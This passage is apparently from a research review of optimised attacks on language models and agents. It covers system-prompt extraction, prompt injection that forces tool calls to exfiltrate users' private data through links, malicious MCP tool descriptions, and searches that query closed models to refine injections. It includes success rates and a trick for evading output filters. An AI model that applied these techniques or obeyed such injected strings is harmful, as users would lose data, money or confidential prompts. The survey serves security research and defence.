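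Here $L_i$ is the loss on the $i$-th target token, and $\alpha$ controls how uneven the weights are. The weights come from a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one and exaggerates the differences between them. If three tokens have losses of 4, 1 and 0.5, a plain average gives each a third of the weight, while the softmax with $\alpha = 1$ gives the first token 93%.

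Wang and Qi developed the method mainly for jailbreaks. In jailbreaks, the tokens with the highest loss tend to concern the format of the answer, such as "sure" or "step", and are similar across questions, so a string that is good at producing them can work on new questions. System prompts don't share such format tokens. The method also helps with extraction, possibly because the opening tokens are the hardest to produce and later ones are easy once copying has begun. In that case, the softmax would automatically put most of the weight on the opening tokens, which is where PLeak starts.

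For the extraction test, Wang and Qi took 170 role prompts from a public collection, optimised a suffix on 80% of them and tested it on the other 34 or so. They made the task harder by adding an instruction never to reveal the prompt. When the model always output its most probable token, the new loss raised token overlap between the reply and the prompt from 0.85 to 0.92, and a stricter measure of string similarity from 0.77 to 0.81. With random sampling, overlap rose from 0.82 to 0.92 and similarity from 0.73 to 0.74.

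This is a modest gain, and with so few test prompts the last difference could easily be chance. The paper's main figures, nearly 100% success with 80% fewer queries, are for jailbreaks. Its extraction test doesn't use exact match, so its results can't be compared directly with PLeak's. Even a suffix optimised with the ordinary loss recovered most of the wording of prompts it had not been optimised on, despite the instruction to keep them secret.

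### Few tests on recent models

Few published experiments appear to have used token-level search to extract system prompts from models released in 2025 or 2026. One of the closest is a small June 2026 test by Yang and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was released in 2024. They gave the attacker access to the model's weights, started from known extraction queries and used GCG to add an optimised suffix to each, with a stand-in for the hidden prompt.

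GPT-4.1 then rated from 1 to 10 how much of the real prompt each reply revealed. Without AREA, the defence that Yang and colleagues were evaluating, the average was 8.02. For another test on the same model, GPT-5.4 wrote four types of readable query, which averaged from 6.09 to 7.54 without AREA. Optimisation may have helped, but the comparison is loose because the readable queries were meant to get past AREA, not to extract as much as possible from an undefended model.

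More recent research often optimises extraction attacks in ordinary language instead. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) describes a method in which one language model writes a query and another studies the reply. The second model updates a guess at the system prompt and describes what is still missing, which guides the next query. The paper calls this feedback a "text gradient", but the method does not use the target model's gradients. *PSM* (2025) describes a parallel shift from single queries, which were enough to recover Bing Chat's prompt in 2023, to conversations that lead the model towards revealing its prompt over several turns.

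Methods like these need only the target's replies, so researchers can use them directly on closed models, which may be one reason token-level experiments have become scarce. That scarcity is not evidence that newer models resist optimised strings, and PLeak's 82% is only weak evidence that they are vulnerable.

### Where the model's attention goes

Yang and colleagues surveyed deployed applications and found that system prompts often leaked even when they contained an instruction to keep them secret. They used open models to investigate why.

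One experiment paired each of ten system prompts with 100 different defensive instructions and tried 200 extraction queries on every pair. That made 200,000 test cases for each of three models: Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. GPT-4.1 compared the replies with the real prompts and picked out clear leaks and clear refusals. Although the test set is large, all the cases use the same ten system prompts, and each model's cases use the same 200 queries.

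Whenever one of these models produces a token, it gives each earlier token an attention weight, which affects how much information it takes from that token. The weights add up to one, so the tokens compete. Yang and colleagues measured the competition between the defensive instruction and the attacker's query with a ratio:

$$\text{DAR} = \frac{A_{\text{def}}}{A_{\text{def}} + A_{\text{adv}}}$$

$A_{\text{def}}$ is the average attention weight on a token of the defensive instruction, and $A_{\text{adv}}$ is the average on a token of the query, both normally measured in the model's last layer. A ratio of 0.5 means equal attention. At 0.1, a query token receives nine times as much attention as an instruction token.

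In all three models, the ratio tended to be lower when the attack succeeded. Yang and colleagues call this "attention drift" and describe it as a progressive shift towards the query during generation. However, they found the same difference at the first token of the reply, so "drift" is not quite the right word, because at least part of the imbalance exists before the model has written anything.

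They also traced where the imbalance arises. The model first computes a score for each earlier token, which measures how well that token matches what the model is currently looking for, and then converts the scores into weights with a softmax. The internal representations of the two groups of tokens differed little in size. The scores slightly favoured the query, and the softmax enlarged the difference. Most scores were negative and contributed little after the softmax, which left a small number of positive ones to decide the outcome. Yang and colleagues approximate the ratio of total attention between the query ($A$) and the defensive instruction ($D$) as

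$$\frac{P_A}{P_D} \approx e^{\mu_A - \mu_D} \cdot \frac{|A|\,\rho_A}{|D|\,\rho_D}$$

where $|A|$ and $|D|$ are the numbers of tokens, $\rho$ is the share of them whose score is not negative, and $\mu$ is the average of those scores.

For Llama-2, about 1.54% of the scores for query tokens were non-negative, and those scores averaged 0.335. The figures for the defensive instruction were 1.39% and 0.242. If both texts are equally long, the formula gives the query about 1.2 times as much attention. The ratio is also about 1.2 for Llama-3.1, and about 1.6 for Mistral. This advantage falls well short of the dominance that Yang and colleagues describe. If the real imbalance is much larger, it probably comes from a few tokens with exceptionally high scores, which averages hide.

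The 200 queries for each model included handwritten attacks, attacks collected online and PLeak's published queries. Yang and colleagues did not report the attention results by type, so it is unknown whether an optimised string attracts attention the same way as a plain request.

The paper's introduction describes attention drift as a root cause of leaks, while later passages say only that it is associated or correlated with them. The comparison supports only the weaker claim, because the successful and failed attacks differed in their text as well as in the attention they received. A query that succeeds for some other reason could attract more attention as a side effect. The output also depends on the information each token supplies, not just on the attention weights. A test of causation would have to change the attention without changing the text.

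AREA comes closest to such a test. It inserts a few trained vectors after the defensive instruction. One part of the training rewards attention to that instruction, and another teaches the model to give a fixed refusal. When Yang and colleagues left out the attention part on Llama-3.1, more of the prompt leaked than with the full method, and the model sometimes refused at first but then complied with the attacker. Untrained vectors gave almost no protection. These results make it more plausible that attention plays a causal role. But leaving out the refusal part weakened the defence slightly more than leaving out the attention part, and training the vectors to shift attention could also change the model's behaviour in other ways.

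## Laboratory experiments on triggering tool calls

Triggering a tool call requires more precise control over the model's output than a jailbreak, which only has to get the first few words of the answer right. A single missing bracket can stop the runtime from recognising the call.

Prompt extraction also requires exact text, but the model can copy that text from earlier in its context. To steal data through a tool call, an attacker needs the model to pick out the private details in a conversation and write them into something like a web address. These details differ for every victim and the attacker doesn't know them in advance, so the search has no single target text.

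### An objective for calls that vary

Fu and colleagues dealt with this by optimising one string against many conversations at once. For each conversation $c^{(j)}$ they wrote out the call they wanted, $y^{(j)}$, with that conversation's details already in the address. If $x$ is the string and $N$ the number of conversations, the basic loss is an average:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log P(y^{(j)} \mid c^{(j)}, x)$$

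The string stays the same while the arguments change, so a string with a low average loss must be getting the model to work out the arguments itself.

This loss gives the opening of the call no special importance, although a mistake there is much more costly. If one stolen keyword comes out wrong, the attacker loses a keyword. If the function name comes out wrong, the attacker gets nothing. Fu and colleagues therefore added a second term for $y_{\text{syn}}$, the longest opening that all the target calls share, which contains the call's syntax and the start of the attacker's address:

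$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{joint}} = \mathcal{L} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{syn}}$$

The loss on a whole call is the loss on its opening plus the loss on the rest, so for each conversation the joint loss equals

$$-(1+\lambda)\log P(y_{\text{syn}} \mid c, x) \;-\; \log P(y_{\text{rest}} \mid c, x, y_{\text{syn}})$$

In other words, the extra term multiplies the weight of the opening by $1+\lambda$ and leaves everything else alone.

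The search is a modified version of GCG. Starting from a row of exclamation marks, as earlier methods did, almost never succeeded, so Fu and colleagues started from a rough description of the task in plain language. Some of these starting prompts already worked fairly often. One for the model Mistral-Nemo produced valid calls 73% of the time, and the search raised this to 90%. For GLM-4, the search raised one prompt's rate from 0% to 90%.

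### Valid calls and stolen data

Fu and colleagues tested their strings on three open text models: GLM-4 (9 billion parameters), Mistral-Nemo (12 billion) and Llama-3.1 (70 billion). The string had to make the model send informative words from the conversation to an outside address, through either a browsing tool or an image link. They ran each test on 100 conversations not used in the search, with three tries at each.

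The table reports validity and precision separately. A call is valid if the output contains exactly the right syntax. Precision is the share of extracted words that occurred in the conversation, counting only runs with a valid call. For comparison, Fu and colleagues also wrote an ordinary English prompt for each setting.

| Model and tool | Valid calls, handwritten | Valid calls, optimised | Precision, handwritten | Precision, optimised |
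|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo, image link | 86% | 90% | 86% | 86–87% |
| GLM-4, browser (data as query) | 32% | 92% | 6% | 86% |
| GLM-4, browser (data as path) | 64% | 87% | 48% | 83% |
| GLM-4, image link | 0% | 84–90% | 0% | 77–86% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, browser | 72% | 79–82% | 92% | 89–90% |

Optimisation made a very large difference on GLM-4 but a small one on the other two models, which already mostly did what the plain English prompt asked. The optimised figures are slightly inflated because the table shows the best of the ten candidate strings from each search.

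Precision is a lenient measure because it counts any word from the conversation, important or not. Fu and colleagues also used GPT-4o to check whether the stolen words captured anything important. On Mistral-Nemo, the optimised strings passed this check in 77% to 84% of conversations and the handwritten prompt in 38%, a difference that does not appear in the precision column. They regard GPT-4o's judgements as less reliable than the word counts.

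A second experiment targeted personal information, such as names, phone numbers and addresses, in 25 real conversations about job, visa and similar applications. The optimised strings produced valid calls far more often than the handwritten prompt, but those calls often contained fewer of the personal details. On Mistral-Nemo, the better of two optimised strings produced a valid call every time, against 40% for the handwritten prompt, and valid calls contained about half of the details in both cases (47% and 51%). On GLM-4, the two optimised strings produced valid calls 92% and 90% of the time, but those calls contained only 22% and 17% of the details. The handwritten prompt produced valid calls 52% of the time, and they contained 61% of the details.

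Multiplying the two figures gives a rough estimate of the share of personal details an attacker would collect overall. On Mistral-Nemo, the share is 47% with the optimised string and 20% with the handwritten prompt. On GLM-4, the handwritten prompt does better, at 32% compared with at most 20% for the optimised strings. These estimates are loose because they come from 25 conversations, but a high rate of valid calls doesn't guarantee that an attacker will collect much of the data.

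Fu and colleagues also hid the attack in images, using PaliGemma, a small model that accepts pictures. Six altered images produced valid tool calls 82% to 88% of the time. Optimising an image is easier than optimising text because pixels, unlike tokens, can change by tiny amounts.

### GCG and TAP on AgentDojo

In their experiments on local models, Fu and colleagues checked the text of the output, and the adversarial string was the user's latest message, so the model had no other request to carry out. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) uses a harder test, AgentDojo. In this simulated environment, an agent (an application that calls tools over several steps) works with mock email, files, bank accounts, travel bookings and workplace chat (Slack). The agent encounters the injected text while carrying out a user's request,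 for example inside a calendar entry. A program then inspects the environment to check whether the agent sent the unwanted email or transferred the money.

Hofer and colleagues chose five user requests and four attacker goals in each of four domains (office workspace, banking, travel and Slack). Pairing each request with each goal in the same domain gave 80 task pairs. They targeted two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, and GPT-5, a frontier model at the time.

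The GCG injections are only partly gibberish. They state the attacker's goal in plain English, and the search optimises the tokens before and after it. GCG tries to make the agent output a sentence such as "I will delete the file" and then write the tool call itself, because an exact JSON call is long and breaks easily.

TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) automatically generates injections written entirely in plain language. An attacking model, here GPT-5, writes several injections, and a judge model, GPT-5-mini, scores the target agent's response to each from 1 to 10. TAP discards the weakest injections, and the attacking model rewrites the others using the scores, the agent's replies and any tool calls. TAP doesn't need access to the target's weights.

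Hofer and colleagues ran four independent searches for each attack and tested each resulting injection six times. The success rate is the share of all tests in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal. A single-task injection is made for one known task pair, while a universal injection must work whatever the user asks.

| Target | Attack | Single-task | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | GCG | 23.0% | 24.1% |
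| Qwen3-4B | TAP | 44.6% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 | GCG, transferred from an open model | under 1% | under 1% |
| GPT-5 | TAP | 4.5% | 4.7% |

On Qwen3-4B, stating the goal as a plain instruction worked about 25% of the time in the Slack tasks, 20% in banking, and almost never in the other two domains. The average was roughly 11%, which the optimised tokens about doubled and GPT-5's rewriting about quadrupled. Success rates still varied widely between domains under optimisation. Single-task TAP reached about 67% on Slack, while the workspace tasks were the hardest and the only ones where universal GCG matched or beat TAP.

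Gemma3-4B resisted GCG better than Qwen3-4B, but this may be partly because it was less able to carry out the attacker's task, since it also did worse on ordinary tasks without any attack. Hofer and colleagues didn't run TAP on Gemma3-4B because they found no compatible way to serve it with tool calls.

The universal results matter most for a third-party attacker, who usually can't know what the victim will ask. Surprisingly, they match the single-task results. Hofer and colleagues suggest that averaging over many tasks helps the search escape dead ends. They optimised the universal injections on 18 task pairs from three domains and held out travel for testing. On Qwen3-4B, TAP's injections worked almost as well on travel as on the tasks used to optimise them, while GCG's lost more of their effect.

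A universal GCG search took 21.9 hours on one data-centre graphics card, compared with 1.5 hours for a single task pair. TAP took 2.4 hours for a universal search and 0.6 hours for a single pair. The universal search still takes less time for an attacker with many targets, since 80 separate GCG searches would take about 120 hours.

### What the ablations show

Hofer and colleagues ran an ablation to test how much the gradient, which is supposed to make GCG practical, contributes to the attack. They replaced the gradient's shortlist of promising tokens with a random selection and kept everything else, including the final choice by true loss. On the Slack and workspace tasks, the random version succeeded about 33% of the time, compared with about 25% for ordinary GCG.

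They conclude that the loss changes too erratically from one string to the next for the gradient to be of much use. If this holds more widely, an attacker could do without gradients, though the random version still needs the target's token probabilities. The result comes from one small model and two domains.

The choice of target text also affected the success rate. On a reduced set of tasks, strings optimised to produce a sentence of agreement succeeded about 13% of the time, compared with about 5% for strings optimised to produce the exact JSON call. The position of the optimised tokens also made a difference on the workspace tasks, where the success rate was about 14% with tokens on both sides of the goal, 8% when they all came before it and 3% when they all came after.

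TAP's success depends heavily on the model that writes the attacks. When GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5 as the attacker, success on Qwen3-4B fell from 44.6% to 36.6% for single-task attacks and from 45.2% to 10.7% for universal attacks. A weaker attacker model can apparently still find wording that works on one task, but has trouble finding wording that works on all of them.

Attacking models also refuse. Some returned nothing usable, and some wrote a well-formed injection that warned the target it was malicious. With GPT-5-mini as the attacker, about 47% of outcomes were empty injections or explicit refusals. Hofer and colleagues reduced this to 23% by revising the instructions and the scoring. Safety training in the attacking model therefore gives the victim some protection, but not much against a persistent attacker.

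### GPT-5 and the limits of transfer

Against GPT-5, the single-task and universal versions of TAP had nearly the same success rate, but the universal injections worked on more task pairs. They succeeded at least once on 30% of the pairs (24 of 80), compared with about 14% for single-task injections. All 24 pairs must be in the three domains used for optimisation, because universal TAP scored 0% on travel. Within those domains, it succeeded at least once on 24 of 60 pairs, which is much less reassuring than the 4.7% success rate.

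Injected text that posed as an urgent order from an administrator often worked on Qwen3-4B at the first attempt, but GPT-5 mostly ignored it and continued with the user's task. The injections that worked on GPT-5 looked like part of that task. One was a bill with the attacker's payment details in the usual place. GPT-5 flagged the account number as odd and asked for confirmation, but it still included the details in its plan. Another was a claim that the agent had to delete a file before it could create the calendar event the user wanted.

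GPT-5 also tended to ask the user a clarifying question before acting. This defeated many attacks, even when the injected text included an instruction not to ask.

The optimised strings did much worse on GPT-5 than the readable ones, but the comparison is uneven because TAP could query GPT-5 and GCG couldn't. To examine transfer more closely, Hofer and colleagues took GCG strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B for 20 task pairs and tried them unchanged on seven other models.

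| Model | Single-task | Universal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

A model almost sixty times larger than the source model was still vulnerable when it belonged to the same family. This fits the assumption behind Fu and colleagues' attack, that a product built on an open model inherits that model's weaknesses. The outlook is better for products whose models are not related to any open model, although Hofer and colleagues note that they used only one source model and that strings optimised on several at once might transfer further.

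### Aiming at the agent's reasoning

Many agents write a few lines of reasoning before each tool call, and some attacks, such as UDora, target that reasoning. UDora looks for places in the agent's response where a phrase announcing the attacker's action would fit, then optimises the adversarial string to make the phrase more likely there. It doesn't have to force the response to open with that phrase.

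Li, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *OTora*, built on this idea. Their final aim was to slow agents down by sending them to a web page with a long puzzle on it, but the first stage is an ordinary forced tool call to fetch the attacker's page. To find the best places in the response, OTora scores each position $j$ for a target phrase $t$ and adversarial string $s$:

$$r_j(t) = \frac{\alpha M_j(t) + \beta P_j(t) + \lambda A_j(t,s)}{|t|+1}$$

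$M_j$ counts how many opening tokens of the phrase the response already contains at that position. $P_j$ is the average probability of those tokens and the next one, and $A_j$ measures the model's attention to the adversarial string while it generates them. The other Greek letters are weights, and $|t|$ is the length of the phrase. The target phrase can also change during the search. If the agent would naturally write "open the page", the search stops optimising for "access the page".

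Li and colleagues compared four optimisers on WebShop, a simulated online shop, with full access to the weights of the agent's model, Llama-3.1-70B. I-GCG is a refinement of GCG. Li and colleagues obtained the UDora figures by running UDora's trigger search themselves.

| Optimiser | Agent made a valid call | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 85% | 1.1 |
| I-GCG | 87% | 0.9 |
| UDora | 89% | 0.75 |
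| OTora | 95% | 0.6 |

The exact values deserve some caution because the paper reports different ones elsewhere. For the same model and shop, with the string planted in material that the agent reads, another table gives 90% for I-GCG and 94% for UDora, which would nearly eliminate OTora's lead. An ablation on this model and shop gives only 74% for OTora's own way of choosing positions, perhaps because it used different settings. In any case, plain GCG reached 85%, far above its 24% on AgentDojo, so OTora's refinements can't be the main reason for the high rates.

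*SEAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that work through many rounds of tool calls. The attacker publishes a malicious tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, and the agent reads the tool's description along with all the others. In one version, the attacker describes the tool as repairing garbled text and plants a garbled-looking string in material the agent is likely to retrieve. In the other, the attacker describes the tool as resolving contradictions and puts the optimised string in that description.

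Zhou and colleagues first tried the garbled-text attack without optimisation, in a task of 20 rounds. The attack stopped working on most models when the garbled text appeared later in the task, and it hardly worked on Qwen-2.5-7B at all. When they then began the model's reasoning with the words "Given the corrupted text", Qwen-2.5-7B chose the malicious tool about 90% of the time or more in every round. Evidently, the model would use the tool once its reasoning mentioned the garbled text, but its reasoning had not been mentioning the text unprompted.

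SEAL therefore optimises the string to make the model write such a phrase itself. It does not optimise for the call's syntax, because an agent that has decided to use a tool already writes the call correctly. The search first finds a separate string for each of many simulated situations, then merges them token by token into one, keeping a replacement only if it raises the average score across all the situations. Without the merging step, the garbled-text attack on Qwen-2.5-7B failed completely in several scenarios.

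The tests covered seven scenarios, with the trigger placed at every possible round after the first, giving 52 runs for each model and version. Across all scenarios, the unoptimised attack succeeded in 8% of runs on Qwen-2.5-7B, and the two versions of SEAL succeeded in 75% and 79%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the unoptimised attack succeeded in 73% of runs, and the two versions of SEAL in 90% and 77%. As with Fu and colleagues' strings, optimisation raised success rates most where the unoptimised version usually failed.

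Zhou and colleagues define a persistent attack by its worst round, but these rates are averages over rounds. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the garbled-text version worked in every round in only two of the seven scenarios. In the Google Maps scenario, it worked in a third of the rounds.

They also report that strings optimised on small open models for the garbled-text version still worked on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. This seems to conflict with the transfer rates below 2% on AgentDojo. A likely explanation is that any model can understand the tool's description, and the string mostly has to look like damaged text. On AgentDojo, a GCG string had to get the agent to carry out an openly unrelated request.

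### Why the rates differ

The same method's success rate can vary widely between tests. UDora scored about 90% in Li and colleagues' shopping test. When Zhou and colleagues adapted it to their own scenarios, it succeeded in 13% of runs on Qwen-2.5-7B and 44% on Llama-3.1-8B.

One reason is that the studies define success differently. Fu and colleagues counted correct syntax, Li and colleagues a valid call to fetch a page, and Zhou and colleagues the choice of the malicious tool. Only Hofer and colleagues required the attack to achieve the attacker's whole goal. Their check of TAP's judge suggests how much this matters, because the judge read only the agent's first response and rewarded signs of intent. On Qwen3-4B it never missed a real success, but only 52.3% of the attacks it approved had worked, and its accuracy was 53.1%. These figures imply that it approved about 98% of the attacks,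 while about 51% succeeded. On GPT-5 it approved about 20%, while 6% succeeded. Counting promising first steps as successes would therefore have made the reported rates two or three times as high.

The goals also differ in difficulty. Fetching one fixed address takes a single short call, whereas some AgentDojo goals take several calls with precise arguments, and the user has asked the agent to do something else. Fu and colleagues' calls had complicated arguments, but the agent had no competing request. They also reported results for their best strings, while Hofer and colleagues averaged over all searches, including failed ones.

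Model size doesn't explain the pattern in any simple way. Plain GCG, run directly on the target's weights, did far better on a 70-billion-parameter model in Li and colleagues' shop than on a 4-billion-parameter model on AgentDojo, the opposite of what one would expect if larger models were safer. Fu and colleagues optimised for the same goal on models of 9, 12 and 70 billion parameters and got somewhat fewer valid calls from the largest. TAP, which ran a new search on each target, succeeded about ten times as often on Qwen3-4B as on GPT-5, but the two models differ in training as well as size.

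The attacker's access to the model has a clearer effect on success rates. Nearly all the high rates for optimised strings come from searches that used the weights of the model under attack. With only query access to two older closed models, Li and colleagues achieved a success rate of at most 58% in any setting.

AgentDojo and WebShop are simulations in which a valid call takes effect without anyone's approval. A real product may require the user's approval before it sends money or opens an unfamiliar address, so the share of valid calls is closer to an upper limit on the harm than to an estimate of it. Some products do come close to that limit, such as LeChat, where Fu and colleagues' strings also worked and which loaded images from outside addresses without the user's approval.

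## Optimised strings tested on closed models and live products

An attacker who can't see a model's weights can optimise a string on an open model and try it on the closed one, or search on the closed model directly using only its replies. Researchers have tried both. In some tests, they reached a closed model through its developer API and wrote the system prompt and tools themselves. In two others, they attacked products that anyone could use, namely Poe (Hui and colleagues) and LeChat and ChatGLM (Fu and colleagues).

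### What makes a string transfer

On AgentDojo, strings optimised on a small Qwen model worked fairly often on much larger Qwen models but almost never on GPT-5 or Claude. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) looked inside models for the causes of such differences, although they studied jailbreak suffixes, not prompt leaks or tool calls. On each of four open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, they ran GCG 100 times for each of 100 harmful questions and tried every suffix on the other 99 questions, which gave 990,000 suffix-question pairs per model.

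Their explanation relies on an earlier finding about how chat models refuse. When a model has read a request, its internal state at the last token is a long vector of numbers. The average vector for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones gives a refusal direction, $v$. Adding $v$ to the state makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model less likely to refuse harmful ones. If $a$ is the state after the request alone and $a_s$ the state after the request plus the suffix, the suffix push is

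$$\Delta = a \cdot v - a_s \cdot v$$

A large positive value means that the suffix has moved the model a long way from refusing.

Suffix push was the best predictor of transfer on three of the four models. On Qwen-2.5-3B, increasing it by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 21, which would raise a 2% chance to 30%. On Llama-3.2-1B, the factor was only about 3. On Vicuna, a stronger predictor was how strongly the question triggered the refusal direction without a suffix. Changes in other directions had smaller effects, raising the odds of success on two models and lowering them on the other two.

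A suffix's odds of working on a new question at most doubled when that question was similar in meaning to the one the suffix was optimised for. Some suffixes failed on the question they were optimised for but worked on others. Hui and colleagues found something comparable in prompt extraction, where the format of the practice prompts mattered more than their subject.

Ball and colleagues tested transfer between only one pair of models. Suffixes optimised on Llama-3.2-1B, the more resistant model, worked on Qwen more often than Qwen's suffixes worked on Llama. This suggests that attackers should optimise suffixes on a model that is hard to attack, but one pair is weak evidence for a general rule.

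They also tried to use the findings to build better suffixes, by adding a reward for suffix push to GCG's loss. On Llama-3.2-1B, this raised the success rate from 1.4% to 2.1% over 40,000 combinations of question and suffix, but a stronger reward lowered it to below 1.4%. The push seems to contribute to success, though suffixes optimised for it still failed about 98% of the time.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to prompt leaks and tool calls. A model told to keep its prompt secret may refuse to reveal it, and a push away from refusal could help an attacker extract it. But models do not normally refuse to write an image link. Ball and colleagues also did not test closed models, because computing the push requires access to the model's internal state.

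### PLeak strings on ten models

Trend Micro's *Exploring PLeak* describes a more direct test of whether prompt-extraction strings transfer between models. The security company collected and generated about 6,000 system prompts, ran PLeak on Llama models, and tried the resulting strings on ten models, including GPT-4, GPT-4o and two Claude 3.5 models.

Trend Micro wrote five system prompts as targets for the test. One was for a mortgage adviser with internal lending rules, and another listed invented database details and an access token. Each string had three attempts at each prompt, and people judged whether the reply overlapped enough with the original prompt to count as a leak.

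Trend Micro concludes that all ten models were susceptible. It was surprised to find that the strings worked better on Mistral's models than on the Llama models it had optimised them for. This result fits poorly with its advice to choose a practice model from the target's family. In a separate test with a small Mistral model on Microsoft's Azure platform, the default content filter did not flag the strings as an attack.

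The bar for "susceptible" may be low, because each string had 15 chances on each model (three attempts at each of five prompts). If attempts are independent, a string that works one time in twenty would leak at least one prompt 54% of the time, and Trend Micro used several strings. The test also can't show that optimisation helped, because it included no handwritten queries for comparison. Models that leaked their prompts might have done so in response to a plain request. Trend Micro sells software that inspects prompts for attacks, which is another reason to want an independent repeat with more prompts. Still, the test is evidence that strings optimised on open models can extract a prompt from some closed models of 2024.

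### Asking the target which string is better

Searching for strings directly on the closed model avoids having to transfer them from another model. Token probabilities are a good signal of the search's progress, but some APIs, such as Anthropic's, return only text.

In *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) got the missing signal by asking the target model for it. They first tried having the model rate its own confidence from 1 to 100. They tested this on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model that reads images, by gradually altering a picture of a dog and asking how sure the model was that the picture contained a dog. The answers were nearly always 0, 5 or 95, so small improvements didn't show.

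Comparisons worked better. Zhang and colleagues gave the model two versions of the picture and asked whether the second was less likely to contain a dog. They could check its answers against its real probabilities. When it wrongly preferred the new version, the two were nearly equal, so the mistake did little harm. It more often missed a real improvement, which slows the search but doesn't misdirect it.

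For prompt injection, the attacker writes the unwanted instruction in plain language and adds a suffix of random tokens. To improve the suffix, the attacker replaces a stretch of it, shows the target model the old and new versions, and asks which is more likely to trigger the unwanted action, such as sending an email. The attacker keeps the version the model picks and repeats. Models usually answer because the question looks harmless, although GPT-4o mini refused to make such comparisons for jailbreaks.

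Zhang and colleagues adapted 56 test cases from AgentDojo, in which a model had to summarise, translate or review a document that contained an injected instruction. An attack succeeded if the model called the unwanted function.

| Model | Before optimisation | Using token probabilities | Using the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 42.1% | 61.4% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 32.1% | 85.7% | 87.5% |
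| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 76.8% | 75.0% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 28.6% | not available | 55.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26.8% | not available | 62.5% |

On both GPT models, the model's own answers guided the search about as well as the token probabilities did, so hiding the probabilities protects a provider less than one might hope. On Claude Sonnet 3.7, the number of successes rose from 15 to 35 out of 56. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the higher rate is wide, about 49% to 74%, but it is still well above the starting rate of 27%.

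The table doesn't show how much of the gain came from the comparisons. A search that tries many suffixes will find some that work by luck, so a fair control would try an equal number of random suffixes without asking the model any questions. Zhang and colleagues report no such control for prompt injection in their main results. The close match with the token-probability search, which had a precise signal, suggests that the model's answers carry real information.

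Zhang and colleagues also argue that more capable models are easier to attack this way, because they make better comparisons. Their image experiments partly support this. The method fooled Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model 47% of the time, compared with 21% for the 7-billion version and 5% for the 3-billion version, which always chose whichever picture came first. But in the same experiment, the method fooled Claude Sonnet 3.7 less often than it fooled the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5. The injection results can't confirm or refute the claim, because Zhang and colleagues adjusted the starting attacks to each model and gave GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 3.5 extra defensive instructions.

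These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may be harder to attack. Hofer and colleagues' readable injections, which also used the target's replies, succeeded in under 5% of tests on GPT-5. The two results come from different tasks, so the gap between them doesn't measure progress between generations, but the low rate on GPT-5 makes a rate of 60% or 70% on current models less likely.

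The attacker also has to send the provider a long series of nearly identical questions. Across images, jailbreaks and injections, the attacks needed between 5 and 450 queries on average. Zhang and colleagues suggest that providers could look for such a series, or train models not to give this kind of feedback. In a finished product, the string also has to work with a system prompt and a tool list that were absent during the search. Zhang and colleagues reproduced one attack in OpenAI's Playground, a page where developers try out models, but did not test an application that someone else had built.

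### Fifty applications on Poe

Hui and colleagues tested other people's applications in their Poe trial. They optimised the four queries on LLaMA-2, using role descriptions as practice prompts. They then randomly selected 50 applications from those with public prompts. The prompts averaged 97 tokens, and the applications could have been using any of several models, including closed ones from OpenAI and Google.

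They ran the four rival attacks from their laboratory tests on the same 50 applications. The table compares the results with those on LLaMA-2 itself, where the target prompts were also role descriptions.

| Attack | Substring match, LLaMA-2 | Substring match, Poe | Exact match, Poe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perez and Ribeiro (handwritten) | 15% | 16% | 2% |
| Zhang and Ippolito (handwritten) | 48% | 24% | 20% |
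| Adapted GCG | 87% | 10% | 8% |
| Adapted AutoDAN | 86% | 26% | 18% |
| PLeak (four queries on Poe) | 99% | 72% | 68% |

Adapted GCG and adapted AutoDAN did equally well on the model they were optimised for, but on Poe the readable AutoDAN queries kept almost a third of their success and the GCG queries about a ninth. Hui and colleagues attribute GCG's larger drop to the many meaningless symbols in its queries, which did not transfer. AutoDAN's queries also recovered more of the system prompt's meaning when they missed the exact text, with an average semantic similarity of 0.81 against 0.38 for GCG.

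PLeak recovered an exact copy from 34 of the 50 applications (68%). Its 95% confidence interval, about 54% to 79%, is far above the 11% to 33% interval for Zhang and Ippolito's queries, so chance can't explain the lead. The number of queries can't explain it either, because PLeak scored 42% with a single query.

However, much of PLeak's advantage over handwritten queries on Poe may come from an added step rather than from optimisation. The attack had the applications return their prompts in a slightly altered form, which an output filter looking for the exact text would miss, and Hui and colleagues then reversed the alteration. They estimate that this step raised substring match by about 50 percentage points. Without it, PLeak's 72% would fall to roughly 22%, slightly below the 24% for Zhang and Ippolito's handwritten queries, which apparently didn't use the step. Hui and colleagues don't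 know whether Poe filtered outputs. They suggest that a feature meant to improve the applications may have accidentally acted as a defence.

The optimised tokens must account for some of PLeak's advantage, since it won easily in the laboratory without altering the output. But the Poe trial doesn't isolate their effect from that of altering the output, and a handwritten query that asked for the same alteration might have done much better than 20%. The gap between 68% and 20% therefore probably overstates the benefit of optimisation.

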